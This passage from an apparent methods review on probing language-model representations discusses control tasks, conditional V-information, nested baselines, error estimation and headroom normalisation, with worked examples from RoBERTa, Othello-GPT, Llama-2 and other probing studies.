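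Choosing a simpler probe does not remove word-level information either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes of varying complexity, measured by the size of their weight matrices. When the probes predicted part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot vector encodes directly.

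Conditional probing has the opposite weakness, because its score does not measure how much of the computation the probe did. As in the earlier xor example, a flexible probe can compute the property itself by combining the baseline with the layer. A control task does show when one probe can memorise far more than another from the same vectors, so it remains useful for comparing probes before choosing a family.

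To condition minimum description length probing on a baseline B, a researcher would compare the number of bits needed to transmit the probe and labels when the receiver has only B and when it has both B and φ. The result depends on how many bits the code assigns to each probe, which Pimentel and colleagues describe as an unavoidable choice of prior.

Control tasks also apply to fewer properties. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, point out that a control based on word types does not fit sentence-level tasks, and that it is unclear how to extend it to multi-word names. For those tasks, they compared their probes with probes on untrained networks. Conditional probing needs only a baseline vector for the same unit of text, such as the average word embedding used for sentiment.

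### Objections to control tasks

In their 2020 paper on information-theoretic probing, Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. A control task gives each word the same tag in every context, which removes the ambiguity that makes part of speech interesting. The best possible probe is then a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly. They question this preference, since people also learn words partly by memorising them.

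This is a good argument against choosing a probe by selectivity alone, but a weaker one against using the control task as a diagnostic, because the task is meant to reward pure memorisation. Conditioning on the word avoids the problem, because a probe on a one-hot baseline is in effect a lookup table for the real tags. Subtracting its score removes, without restricting the probe, what memorisation can achieve.

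The two groups also disagree about what the probes' mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang found that the probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "-s" as plural, for example "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, so its output no longer reflected what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more flexible probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler one misrepresents the layer more often. The overall accuracies are 97.3% and 97.2%, a difference too small to favour either side much.

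A more serious problem concerns what control accuracy measures. Instead of training the usual classifier, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a short sequence of vectors that, placed before the input, makes the language model GPT-2 output the label itself. Prompting learned very little on its own when tested on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. It tagged 13.1% of words correctly, barely above the 12.6% reached by always choosing the most common tag, while an ordinary probe with hidden layers reached 47.9%.

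The control task gave the opposite result. On the trained GPT-2, prompting had a control accuracy of 74.48%, compared with 69.58% for the probe with hidden layers and 48.75% for a linear probe. Prompting also had the lowest selectivity of the three. When Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random copy, accuracy fell to 7.66% for prompting, 45.71% for the probe with hidden layers and 35.76% for the linear probe. Only the network had changed, so control accuracy must depend on the representation as well as on the probe.

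That result contradicts Hewitt and Liang's claim that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself", if this means that the representation makes no difference. But the rest of their paper does not rely on that reading. They say that the probe has to identify each word from its vector, and they explain the ELMo puzzle by assuming that this is easier in one layer than in another. They also compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials. Control accuracy is therefore best understood as a joint measure of the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be read from the layer. Researchers can use it to compare probes on the same layer or, with the same probe, to compare how well different layers preserve the word.

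Random weights raised control accuracy in the ELMo experiment and lowered it in the GPT-2 experiment. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, while Li and colleagues randomised every weight in GPT-2. A random network is therefore not a more neutral control than random labels.

The dependence on the representation also affects how to interpret differences in selectivity between layers. Aduah and Meyer measured selectivity for part of speech in seven models and six African languages, using a probe with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was low in the early layers, peaked in the deeper ones and then fell slightly. They interpret this pattern as showing how syntactic knowledge is distributed across the layers. But selectivity would also rise if tagging accuracy stayed level while individual words became harder to identify,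 as they did between ELMo's two layers. Reporting control accuracy separately would help distinguish these explanations, and a conditional score would measure more directly what each layer adds beyond the word itself.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended control tasks against the information-theoretic critique. They start from an exact identity for a probe's log loss:

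loss = H(Y) − I(φ;Y) + excess loss

A probe's loss can be low because the representation is informative, which makes I(φ;Y) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the excess small. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the representation and the probe is valid after all.

They also claim that selectivity, measured in log loss, estimates the information in the representation with essentially the same error as the gain over a baseline that Pimentel and colleagues proposed. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. That would hold if every token had its own random tag, but in Hewitt and Liang's task the word determines the tag, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the control tag. With perfect probes and no unseen words, the control loss would be zero and selectivity would equal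 −H(Y|φ), which is never positive. The gain over a baseline is never negative with perfect probes.

Zhu and Rudzicz measured the rank correlation between selectivity and gain across more than 10,000 probe settings. It was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlations this close to zero mean that the choice of criterion strongly affects which probe looks best. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless call the agreement high, because switching between accuracy and log loss within one method gave similarly low correlations.

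### Shuffling labels within groups

A random-label control measures different things depending on how the researcher assigns the labels. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues shuffled tags among individual tokens and scored the probe on its own training data. No rule connects the shuffled tags to the words, so the score measures only how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each word the same tag wherever it appeared, so their probe can apply what it learned to new text. A third option is to shuffle the real labels within groups of examples that share a baseline value.

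Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this design to study how language models reason in writing. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 25 kinds of problem step by step, and stored the model's internal vector at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each vector into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it was not, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

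The probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. On problems held out from training, it averaged 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen over the 25 tasks. But vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a vector's position and predicting the success rate there.

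Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. The first adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task by giving the same random label to all vectors at a given position, instead of to all instances of a word type. Probes on these labels averaged 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen. The second control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the label no longer depends on which problem the vector came from. Probes on the shuffled labels averaged 0.552 and 0.532, and probes on the real labels scored 0.284 and 0.263 higher. The difference was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement.

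The shuffled labels preserve exactly what position predicts about the real outcome, which a random label for each position does not. The difference between the scores therefore tests for information beyond position, as does conditional probing with position as the baseline. The two methods are still not equivalent, because the control probe must decode position from the vector. If it does this poorly, its score is too low and the difference is too large.

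The two-tag language shows how large this error can be. Suppose that a layer encodes the tag of every token but not the word, and that a researcher shuffles the real tags among the tokens of each word. Unambiguous words keep their tags, but half of the ambiguous tokens get a tag that differs from the one the layer encodes. The layer doesn't indicate which words are ambiguous, so the best control probe assigns 87.5% probability to the encoded tag on every token, for a loss of 0.54 bits. The loss on the real tags is zero, so the difference is more than twice the 0.25 bits that the layer adds beyond the word.

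Giving the baseline to both probes corrects this. With a one-hot word vector alongside the layer, the lowest loss on the shuffled tags is H(Y|B), because the layer says nothing about a shuffled tag once the word is known. Subtracting the loss on the real tags then gives

H(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,φ) = I_V(φ→Y|B)

This is the conditional score. The shuffled version takes an extra round of training, but its practical advantage is that both probes can overfit to the layer, because both fit weights to the same varying inputs. A baseline probe that receives zeros in place of the layer cannot overfit to it.

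For the reasoning vectors, the corresponding experiment would give the position to both the real-label and shuffled-label probes. But shuffling labels across problems removes differences in problem difficulty from the control labels. A probe that only recognised easy problems would therefore outscore its control, even if it could not identify which vectors within one chain of reasoning recover the answer.

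## Which baseline to condition on

The baseline determines what a conditional score measures. For example, RoBERTa's top layer adds 0.219 bits about part of speech beyond the word's embedding, but probably very little beyond layer eleven, which on its own scores slightly higher than the top layer.

Researchers have compared probes with at least seven kinds of baseline. The table shows what a positive conditional score means for each, and what it does not rule out.

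| Baseline | What the layer adds if the score is positive | What the score does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Label base rates | Anything about the property that depends on the input | The input gives the property away |
| Word identity | Information that varies between uses of the same word | The layer only copies neighbouring words |
| Layer zero | Information the probe cannot read from the embedding | The layer recodes the word itself |
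| Previous layer | Information the probe cannot read one layer down | A still lower layer already had it |
| Position | Information beyond where the token stands | The word at that position gives the property away |
| Surface features of the text | Knowledge or computation that those features do not supply | Richer surface features would supply it |
| The model's own output probabilities | Information that those probabilities do not express | The text gives the property away |

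Base rates are the weakest of these baselines, and ordinary V-information already uses them. Choosing between word identity and layer zero as the baseline matters only when the probe cannot recover each word's usual label from its embedding.

A sensible baseline includes whatever the least interesting explanation for a high probe score relies on. But if the baseline alone determines the property, a good enough probe can predict the property without the layer, so the layer adds nothing.

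### Disc placement in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. The state of a square depends on who played there and on any later flips. Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves, so a probe that reads the board from its vectors might rely on the effects of the flips or merely on a record of who played where.

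Garg made that record the baseline. For each square, it shows whether anyone has played there, which player did so and how many moves ago, along with some details about the timing and location of recent moves. It amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg ran the network on 1,000 games of random legal moves, split the games into training, selection and test sets, and fitted a separate linear probe for each square. This is a true conditional test. Adding the layer to the baseline lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for the labels black, white and empty, but raised it by 18.0 points for the labels mine, theirs and empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Both tests use the same network and baseline, and adjacent layers (five and six), so the labels must account for nearly all of the difference.

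The rules of the game probably explain this. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to represent which discs belong to the mover, but not their colour. A disc's colour is the xor of whether it belongs to the mover and whose turn it is, and an affine probe cannot compute an xor.

The score of −0.1 therefore does not mean that the network ignores flips. The choice of labels also affects the baseline, which records each placement relative to the player about to move. That format suits the second set of labels, which probably explains why the baseline does four points better on them. With the black and white labels, the layer did not improve on the baseline, even though the baseline's format suits those labels less well.

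### Text-only baselines for published probes

Garg also computed text-only baselines for several well-known claims about language models. Each comparison subtracts the score of a classifier that takes only the text as input from the score of a separate, published probe that takes the model's vectors. No probe takes both.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can predict the coordinates of a place from Llama-2's vectors for its name. Garg's baseline counts the sequences of two to four characters in the name and uses no language model. The scores are R² values.

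| Places | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Spelling does well because names contain clues. Some American entries include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and New York entries often contain a borough or a number. For New York, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's score lies within the spelling baseline's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

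The model received only the name, so its vectors cannot contain information about the location that an ideal reader of the name would lack. A positive score here means that the model supplies geographical knowledge that a classifier could not learn from the labelled names. For part of speech, the usual question is instead whether a layer has used the rest of the sentence.

Conditioning could change the New York result but would be unlikely to overturn the other two. If all the predictors are the best in a single family, a probe on both inputs does at least as well as the better of the two separate probes, and R² cannot exceed 1. The conditional score must then lie between two limits:

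max(0, R² from φ − R² from B) ≤ conditional score ≤ 1 − R² from B

For world places and the 70B model, this range is 0.30 to 0.39. For New York and the 7B model, it is 0 to 0.67, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. That model's vectors might have lost most of the spelling while keeping some knowledge of the city, and only a joint probe could show whether they did. The limits are approximate because Garg chose the best of several linear and nonlinear methods for the text, while the published probes are linear.

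#### Truth across datasets

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on statements of a different kind. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, in both the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. Garg trained a classifier on the words and character sequences of the same number comparisons, and it classified 49% of the translations correctly, no better than chance. So wording does not explain the transfer, though it does explain results within the number datasets, where the wording classifier is 97% to 99% accurate.

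Conditioning might hurt here. A joint probe trained on the number comparisons could fit nearly all its training labels from wording alone, and would then gain little from using the model's vectors. Its accuracy on the translations might fall towards 49%, even though a probe on the vectors alone reaches 97%. The guarantee that an extra input cannot hurt the best probe applies only when the training and test examples come from the same distribution. For transfer tests like this one, it is safer to score the baseline and the vectors separately.

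Subtracting the baseline's accuracy can also mislead when the distribution changes. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cues it learned now indicate the opposite answer. The 70B model's probe is 55% accurate on the same test, which is 55 points above the baseline but only 5 points above chance. Garg compares such scores with both chance and the baseline.

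#### User attributes

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the vectors of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's baseline, a wording classifier that takes only the conversation as input, reaches 92% to 98%, and each probe's accuracy lies within the baseline's confidence interval.

Conditioning would not help much here either, because the baseline for age is already 98% accurate and the layer could add at most two percentage points. The main problem is that language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and the wording reveals the attribute. As Garg notes, we can't conclude from the scores that the model represents its user, or that it doesn't. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

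### Removing a shortcut from the data

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models with a baseline made from surface features of a single word. In one test, they removed the question about a word's last letter from the prompt and measured how much of the probe's advantage over a baseline remained, to see whether the model's vectors at the end of the prompt still encoded that letter.

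About half of the probe's advantage remained (0.503) against a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but none remained (−0.009) against a classifier given the word's length and which letters it contains. The probe predicted the last letter no better than that classifier did. This comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's, so the vectors might still add something to the features in a joint probe.

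Acharya and colleagues also probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question. For the last letter, 73% of the advantage over the surface features was already present at layer zero, the embedding. To measure what later layers contribute, a researcher would need to condition on the embedding as well.

Their counting task, which asks how often a letter occurs in a word, shows another way to deal with a baseline. At first, only 2 of the 16 models had vectors that predicted the answer better than the surface features did. Length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer, because a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. They then rebuilt the dataset so that length, the number of repeated letters and the letter in question were almost useless for predicting the count. This weakened the baseline,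 and 14 of the 16 models beat it. Researchers who control the examples can balance them in this way to remove a shortcut without a joint probe.

### Base rates of banned ingredients

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients out of its recipes. The best probe, which reads the model's vector at the end of the prompt, beats a baseline that uses each ingredient's own base rate by only 6.4 points. The margin would be 18.8 points over a baseline that always gives the more common answer across all ingredients. That second baseline is weaker because the rates differ so much between ingredients: the model leaves out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19% of the time.

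The study subtracts the base rates' score from the probe's, but conditioning on the base rates would aim to measure the same quantity. The probe has a separate output for each ingredient, with its own constant term, so it can reproduce the base rates by setting all its other weights to zero. Giving it the rates as an extra input would add nothing. A score well below the base rates is therefore a sign of a training problem. A linear probe on the final layer scored 9.0 points below them, probably because it had 4,096 weights per ingredient and only 900 training dishes.

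Nearly all of the 6.4 points come from soy sauce and sugar. An ingredient can be missing because the training suppressed it or because the dish doesn't normally include it. Scandinavian salmon has no soy sauce regardless of training, so a probe that recognises the cuisine could beat the base rates without detecting anything about the constraint.

The natural next baseline is whether each dish normally contains the ingredient. According to the study, no objective record of this exists, and taking it from a model's recipes would make the test depend on the system being tested. The study suggests repeating the experiment with banned library calls in code, where the task shows whether a call is relevant. Until someone does this, the margin cannot count as evidence that the model represents its constraint.

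### Emphasis within the same word

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested whether text models encode which words a speaker will stress. A program had labelled every word in the audiobooks they used with one of three levels of emphasis. Always predicting a word's most common level is 62.0% accurate. A linear probe on the embedding layer of Qwen3.8 27B reaches 62.9%, and the same probe on the best layer reaches 66.7%. Subtracting the embedding layer's accuracy from the best layer's gives a margin of 3.8 points.

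Their second test holds the word fixed. They took 948 word types that speakers emphasise only some of the time, and measured how often the probe ranks an emphasised use of a word above an unemphasised use of the same word. Chance is 0.5. The best layer scores 0.69, the embedding layer scores 0.52, and a classifier given only the word's position in the sentence scores 0.54.

Comparing uses of one word is close to conditioning on word identity, although no probe receives the word as an extra input. In a joint probe with a one-hot word vector, the word adds the same number to the score of each of its uses, so it cannot change their order. The comparison therefore gives the layer no credit for identifying the word and no penalty for failing to. The two methods still differ in training, because a probe on the layer alone has to use some of its weights to tell words apart. A joint probe could leave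 that to the baseline and might rank the uses better.

### Adding log probability to the layer

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is a natural baseline for grammaticality. If a layer predicts grammaticality no better than this probability does, the model may encode only how likely a sentence is. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary sentences and on copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They tested the probes on standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

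Their main comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's. On one English collection, the probe on Gemma-2-9B ranks a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one 79% of the time. The baseline, average log probability per token, does so 58% of the time, so the difference is 21 percentage points.

They also ran a conditional test with the roles reversed, adding the log probability to the probe on the layer, and found no consistent improvement across models or test sets. This test estimates I_V(B→Y|φ), what the baseline adds to the layer, rather than I_V(φ→Y|B), what the layer adds to the baseline. The reversed test cannot replace I_V(φ→Y|B), which has very different values for a layer of pure noise and a layer that determines the label perfectly.

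Together, however, the two results give an estimate of the missing score, because the conditional score equals the subtracted score plus what the baseline adds to the layer. For Gemma-2-9B, the subtracted score is about 21 points and the reversed test's result is close to zero, so the layer should add roughly 21 points to the log probability. The weakness of this estimate is that the joint probe learned its weights on artificially damaged sentences, so it may have given the log probability the wrong weight for more natural errors.

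The reversed test suggests that the layer already contains the log probability's information about grammaticality. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues predicted the log probability from the vector at a sentence's last token with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model.

### Nested baselines

Often no single baseline is clearly right. Garg recommends reporting the score against a series of baselines, each containing everything in the one before, so readers can see where the score disappears. For Othello, the first baseline records only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether anyone played there in the last four moves and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds the full record of placements. The table gives percent accuracies for linear predictors, and the margins are subtracted scores.

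| Baseline | Black, white, empty | Layer's margin | Mine, theirs, empty | Layer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 56 | +18 | 56 | +43 |
| Recent moves added | 60 | +14 | 57 | +42 |
| Placements added | 76 | −2 | 80 | +19 |

When the labels are black and white, a linear probe on the placements, the third baseline, does at least as well as a probe on the layer. A researcher who stopped at the second baseline would wrongly conclude that the layer adds 14 points. With the other labels, the layer beats every baseline by a large margin.

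In the emphasis study, the best layer's 66.7% is well above the accuracy of the word's usual label. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also gave every word type a fixed random vector and trained a recurrent network on the labelled sentences. This network's only information about English comes from those sentences, yet it reaches 66.6%. The same kind of network trained on Qwen's vectors reaches 67.8%, only 1.2 points higher. The model's layers make contextual information about emphasis linearly readable, but they add little that a recurrent network could not learn from about two million labelled words.

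Some conclusions hardly depend on the choice of baseline. Garg fine-tuned a network on molecules, then probed it for the energy of one electron orbital, using four baselines that ranged from chemical composition to a detailed list of physical properties. Across these baselines, R² rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, while the layer's R² was 0.56.

As the baselines grow, a subtracted score can only fall, apart from estimation error, because the layer's own score stays fixed while the baseline's improves. A conditional score can move either way. If A stands for the features added to the baseline B, the definitions give

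I_V(φ→Y|B) − I_V(φ→Y|B,A) = I_V(A→Y|B) − I_V(A→Y|B,φ)

The left side is the fall in the layer's score when A joins the baseline. The right side is what A adds without the layer minus what it adds with the layer. If the layer already makes everything useful in A readable, the last term is zero, and the score falls by what A adds to the old baseline. If A is more useful with the layer than without it, the score rises, so a rise in the series is a sign that the layer and the new features together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. In the earlier example where the baseline is the label plus noise and the layer is the noise, the layer adds nothing on its own but adds 0.5 bits once the baseline is known.

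For part of speech, a series might start with the word's identity and then add the identities of its neighbours. A layer that only copied the neighbouring words could score above zero at the first step but not at the second. The series has to stop before it includes the whole sentence in a form the probe can fully use, because every layer is a function of the sentence and would then score zero. Garg also advises researchers to choose the baseline before seeing the probe's scores, since a long enough list of baselines will usually include one that the layer can beat.

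## How to read the size of a result

RoBERTa's eighth layer provides 0.227 bits about part of speech beyond what the word's embedding provides, and its first layer adds 0.006 bits about sentiment. We need the estimation error to tell whether 0.006 differs from zero, and 0.227 is large only if the embedding left little uncertainty about part of speech.

### Scores smaller than the error

Conditional V-information is never negative, but an estimate of it can be, because a trained probe has to learn from a finite number of labels which inputs to ignore. The estimate is too low when the joint probe's held-out loss exceeds its V-entropy by more than the baseline probe's does. The joint probe usually has the larger excess, because it fits more weights to the same data. For an unregularised probe whose family contains the true distribution, a standard large-sample approximation puts the cost of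 k extra weights at

k / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of independent training examples. With two labels, only the difference between the two rows of W affects the forecast, so a RoBERTa-base layer brings 768 extra weights. A layer of pure noise would then score about −0.055 bits with 10,000 training examples and about −0.006 with 100,000. A useful layer's score would be too low by a similar amount. The error has the opposite sign when the baseline probe has the larger excess, as can happen with rare words in a one-hot baseline.

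In the sentiment losses that Hewitt and colleagues published, differences of 0.004 bits can arise from estimation error alone. Adding layer zero to RoBERTa's layer 4 raises the loss from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, although an extra input cannot raise the V-entropy of an affine family. The loss for layer zero is 0.643 bits in the single-layer set-up and 0.639 in the double-width one, even though both estimate the same V-entropy.

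The two estimates of the baseline loss for sentiment differ by 0.004 bits, and the first layer's score is barely larger than that. It is 0.006 bits with one estimate and 0.010 with the other, and neither figure is good evidence that the layer adds anything. The score of 0.227 bits for part of speech doesn't have this problem, because the two baseline losses for that property differ by only 0.001. The 2021 tables give no error bars, so a reader can only infer the error from inconsistencies like these, which give only a minimum for it.

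### Putting an interval on the score

Both probes make forecasts for the same held-out examples, so each example i has a difference in loss:

dᵢ = lossᵢ(B) − lossᵢ(B,φ)

The conditional score is the mean of these differences. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of examples. Pairing the losses makes this error smaller because both probes tend to do badly on the same examples. Suppose each probe's loss has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits over 1,000 sentences, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.95. Treating them as unrelated samples gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07 bits around the score. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 bits, which gives an interval of ±0.016 bits.

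Words from the same sentence are not independent examples, so researchers studying word-level properties should resample whole sentences or documents. Garg similarly resamples whole Othello games.

This interval treats the trained probes as fixed. Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much the result varies with randomness in training. For an affine probe, log loss is a convex function of the weights, so every run that fully converges reaches the same training loss, and differences between seeds mostly reflect incomplete training. The researcher also has to vary the training sample to measure how much the score depends on which examples were labelled.

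Each probe needs its own regularisation. Hewitt and colleagues give one optimiser setting for all their probes, with a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and halves after each epoch that doesn't improve on the lowest validation loss so far. A setting that suits a probe with 768 inputs may let one with 1,536 overfit, which lowers the layer's score for reasons unrelated to the layer.

A good solution is to give the joint probe one penalty for the baseline's weights and another for the layer's. If the options for the layer's penalty include a very large one, tuning can effectively remove the layer from the probe, so the score should rarely fall far below zero. The final score has to come from examples not used for tuning, because the best of many settings will look better than it is on the examples used to choose it.

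### Differences that accuracy hides

Accuracy measures only whether the most probable label is correct. Suppose a word is a noun in 80% of its uses, and a layer divides the word's uses into two equal groups, one with 95% nouns and the other with 65%. The best guess is "noun" in both groups, so accuracy stays at 80%. The average loss falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits, because the probe can now assign "noun" a probability of 95% in one group and 65% in the other, instead of 80% everywhere.

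Log loss can also improve while accuracy gets worse. For sentiment at RoBERTa's layer 7, adding layer zero lowers the loss from 0.462 to 0.451 bits but also lowers accuracy from 87.7% to 86.9%. Both results can be correct, because non-negativity applies to the lowest reachable log loss, and the probe that reaches it may classify fewer examples correctly than another probe in the family.

A few confident mistakes can dominate log loss. A probe that gives the true label a probability of 0.1% loses about 10 bits on that example. One such mistake among 1,000 sentences raises the average by 0.01 bits, which is roughly the whole improvement from adding layer zero to layer 7. Reporting both measures helps readers notice such cases.

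### Properties measured in numbers

For a numerical property, such as the latitude of a place, the conditional score becomes a familiar quantity from regression. Garg derives this for a probe that forecasts a Gaussian distribution with mean m(x) and a fixed variance of 1/2. With natural logarithms, its loss on one example is

−ln p(y|x) = (y − m(x))² + ½ ln π

The last term is the same for every forecast, so minimising the log loss means minimising the squared error. Let MSE_B be the lowest mean squared error that the family can reach from the baseline, and MSE_{B,φ} the lowest from both inputs. The constants cancel, and

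I_V(φ→Y|B) = MSE_B − MSE_{B,φ}

This difference depends on the units of Y. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres would multiply it by 10,000. Dividing by the variance of Y removes the units, and since R² = 1 − MSE / Var(Y),

I_V(φ→Y|B) / Var(Y) = R²_{B,φ} − R²_B

The right-hand side is the gain in R² from adding φ to a regression that already contains B. Statisticians make the same comparison between nested regressions, where the larger model contains every predictor in the smaller one. Ordinary least squares never gives the larger model a lower R² on the data used for fitting, so even a layer of noise would appear to add something. Probing studies avoid this by computing R² on held-out data, where the gain can be negative.

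The score also cannot detect differences in how reliable the forecasts are, because the probe's variance is fixed. A layer that adds information about reliability without changing any of the means would score zero.

### Headroom and the normalised score

If the baseline explains 40% of a property's variance and adding the layer raises this to 55%, the gain of 15 percentage points is a quarter of the 60 that remained. A score in bits has a similar limit, because the joint probe's loss on a set of labels cannot fall below zero. The conditional score therefore cannot exceed H_V(Y|B). The table applies this limit to RoBERTa's best layer for each property.

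| Property | Bits left by layer zero | Best conditional score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.335 | 0.227 | 68% |
| Dependency label | 1.466 | 0.873 | 60% |
| Named entities | 0.391 | 0.228 | 58% |
| Sentiment | 0.639 | 0.188 | 29% |

The score for dependency labels is almost four times the score for part of speech in bits, but slightly lower as a share of the uncertainty left by the embedding. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) raise this problem as an objection to probing in general, since a probe's loss depends on the complexity and scale of the property. Dividing by the remaining uncertainty makes scores for different properties easier to compare.

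A loss of zero may be out of reach, however, even for a perfect reader of the whole sentence. Some sentences are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. The ceiling is the best prediction that the full input X allows, and the headroom is the distance from the baseline to that ceiling:

headroom = H_V(Y|B) − H(Y|X)

normalised score = I_V(φ→Y|B) / headroom

For numerical properties, the headroom is the ceiling's R² minus the baseline's, and the normalised score is the gain in R² divided by the headroom. The idea of an upper reference point predates Garg's preprint. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) lists a "skyline" model, or upper bound, next to the baseline among the components of a probing study.

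If the best possible loss for part of speech is 0.05 bits, the headroom is 0.285 bits, and RoBERTa's eighth layer closes 80% of it instead of 68%. Nobody knows this minimum loss, H(Y|X), for real text. A researcher can estimate it by training the strongest available predictor on the full input, but that predictor's loss will be above the true minimum, which makes the headroom too small and the normalised score too high. Assuming a minimum loss of zero makes the headroom too large and the score too low. Apart from estimation error in the losses, the true share lies between the two results, so reporting both is more informative than choosing one.

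Normalising can change how results compare across data sets. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on single-cell measurements of gene activity, for the effective precision of each gene's measurements. The baseline was how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another, while the baseline's was 0.60 and 0.13. The first result looks much stronger, but the probe covered a similar share of the headroom in both, 57% and 52%. Garg did not give the baseline to the probe on scGPT, so these are subtracted scores.

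The ratio becomes erratic when the headroom is small. In the study of user attributes, wording alone predicted nearly everything. The probe for gender was two percentage points more accurate than the baseline, which gave a normalised score of 0.27, and the probe for education was one point less accurate, which gave a score of −0.24. Garg therefore uses the raw accuracies to interpret these results.

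### A shift in the data

Garg's main experiment shows how a conditional score can fall even though the network extracts the same share of the available information. It uses simulated meta-analyses, each of which combines several studies of one effect. Study i reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. The best weight for a study is

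wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer τ² from how widely their estimates scatter. The property is the logarithm of the sum of the study weights, and the baseline contains only the sampling variances.

The network was the largest of five small Transformers, with about 794,000 parameters. Garg probed its last layer first on data like its training data, where sampling variance typically made up 31% of the total variance, and then on data with much noisier studies, where it typically made up 71%. All the probes were linear, and the figures are averages over five seeds.

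| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| R² from the baseline | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| R² from baseline and layer | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Estimated headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Normalised score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The network still recovered about the same share of the headroom on the shifted data. The conditional gain fell by about half because the headroom shrank by almost the same proportion, so the gain alone would wrongly suggest that the network represents the property about half as well. With τ² itself as the property, the gain fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the normalised score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

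Headroom can shrink because the property depends less on the hidden quantity, which raises the baseline, or because the input reveals less about the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Both happened here, but the lower ceiling mattered more. The baseline's R² rose from 0.01 to 0.09, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg could compute these values exactly because the simulation follows known rules.

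The exact values also show that 0.95 is too high. Garg estimated the ceiling in the table with a linear probe on summary features of the input, which reached only 0.63 on the familiar data. Dividing the same gains by the exact headroom, 0.81 and 0.37, gives about 72% and 83%. The share still does not fall under the shift, so the main conclusion holds, but a linear probe misses more than a quarter of the available information on the familiar data. With real data, there is usually no exact ceiling to check the estimate against. The experiment comes from a single preprint and uses small models on simulated data, so it shows that a falling score can mislead, but not how often this happens in language models.

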